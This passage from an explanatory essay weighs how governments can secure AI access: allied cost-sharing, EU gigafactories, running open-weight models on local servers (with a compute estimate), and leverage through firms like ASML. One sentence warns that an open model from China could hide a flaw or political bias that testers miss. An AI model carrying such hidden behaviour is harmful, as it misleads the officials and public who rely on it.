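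Allies could share that cost. The EU, Britain, Canada and Japan together produce about as much as the United States, so 0.4% of their combined output would pay for a programme as large as the Manhattan Project at its peak. Airbus is an encouraging precedent. European governments supported it from around 1970, and in 2003 it delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. But overtaking Boeing took more than 30 years, while AI models become outdated in months.

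Partners also tend to demand that some of the work be done in their own countries. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026) reports that the EU will spread its gigafactories over at least seven countries. That may win votes and reduce the damage from a power cut, but large training runs are easier on one site, where chips can exchange data quickly. Allies can also open such projects to countries outside their region. Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) reports that companies from the United States, Britain, Japan and India may join the European bids. American participation brings money and experience, but also some of the dependence that Europe is trying to reduce, and a partnership led by Washington would bring more of it.

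The cheapest option is to adapt open models. Once a government has downloaded the weights, nobody can withdraw them. By a rough calculation, running these models for officials in an emergency would take little computing power. If 500,000 officials each used 50,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, the system would have to process about 870,000 tokens a second. If a server with eight chips can handle 10,000 tokens a second, the government would need 87 servers, or about 700 chips. Even if that estimate is ten times too low, 7,000 chips are far fewer than a single gigafactory would have.

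However, open models are weaker than the best closed ones, and many of the strongest open models come from China. A government could run a Chinese model on an isolated network to prevent it from sending data to China, but testers might still miss a hidden flaw or a political bias. The developer could also stop publishing new versions. Adapting open models is therefore a good way to keep hospitals and tax offices running, but these models are poorly suited to defending a network against a state that has a frontier model.

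A country could instead specialise in something that AI developers everywhere need. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, which gives the Netherlands far more influence over AI than its size would suggest. Britain hopes to specialise similarly in chip design and safety testing, and UK Sovereign AI Fund argues that Britain "does not need to build every model".

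Such influence is hard to use. ASML has never sold its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, largely because of American pressure on the Dutch government. The machines also contain American parts, so American export law applies to them too. If the Netherlands stopped deliveries to punish the United States, it would hurt its own leading company. Existing factories would keep making chips for a while, so stopping deliveries would not quickly restore a ministry's access to an AI model it had lost.

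### Does it matter who owns the model?

Sceptics think governments worry too much about ownership. They agree with Jeffrey Ding that using an invention widely matters more than inventing it. On this view, a government should buy the best model available and spend its money on training staff, cleaning up records and redesigning services. Estonia began something like this in 2025, giving about 20,000 secondary-school students access to AI assistants and training their teachers. The European bidders' complaint about demand supports the sceptics, because a data centre has little value if few local companies know how to use it.

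Their argument is strong for industry and everyday government, where a few days without a model would be disruptive but seldom disastrous. It is weaker for defence, because a supplier is most likely to impose conditions during a war, when replacing its model is hardest. Wide use also makes a withdrawal more damaging, because a country that uses foreign AI in every hospital, rather than in a few offices, cannot wait for access to return.

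Governments can reduce that risk without owning a frontier developer. They could write software that works with several models, keep an open model ready on local servers, and employ enough people who can check the models' output. These measures cost much less than a gigafactory, though they give ministers less to show the public. A government could also measure its dependence by switching off its main supplier's AI systems for a day and recording which offices could still do their work.
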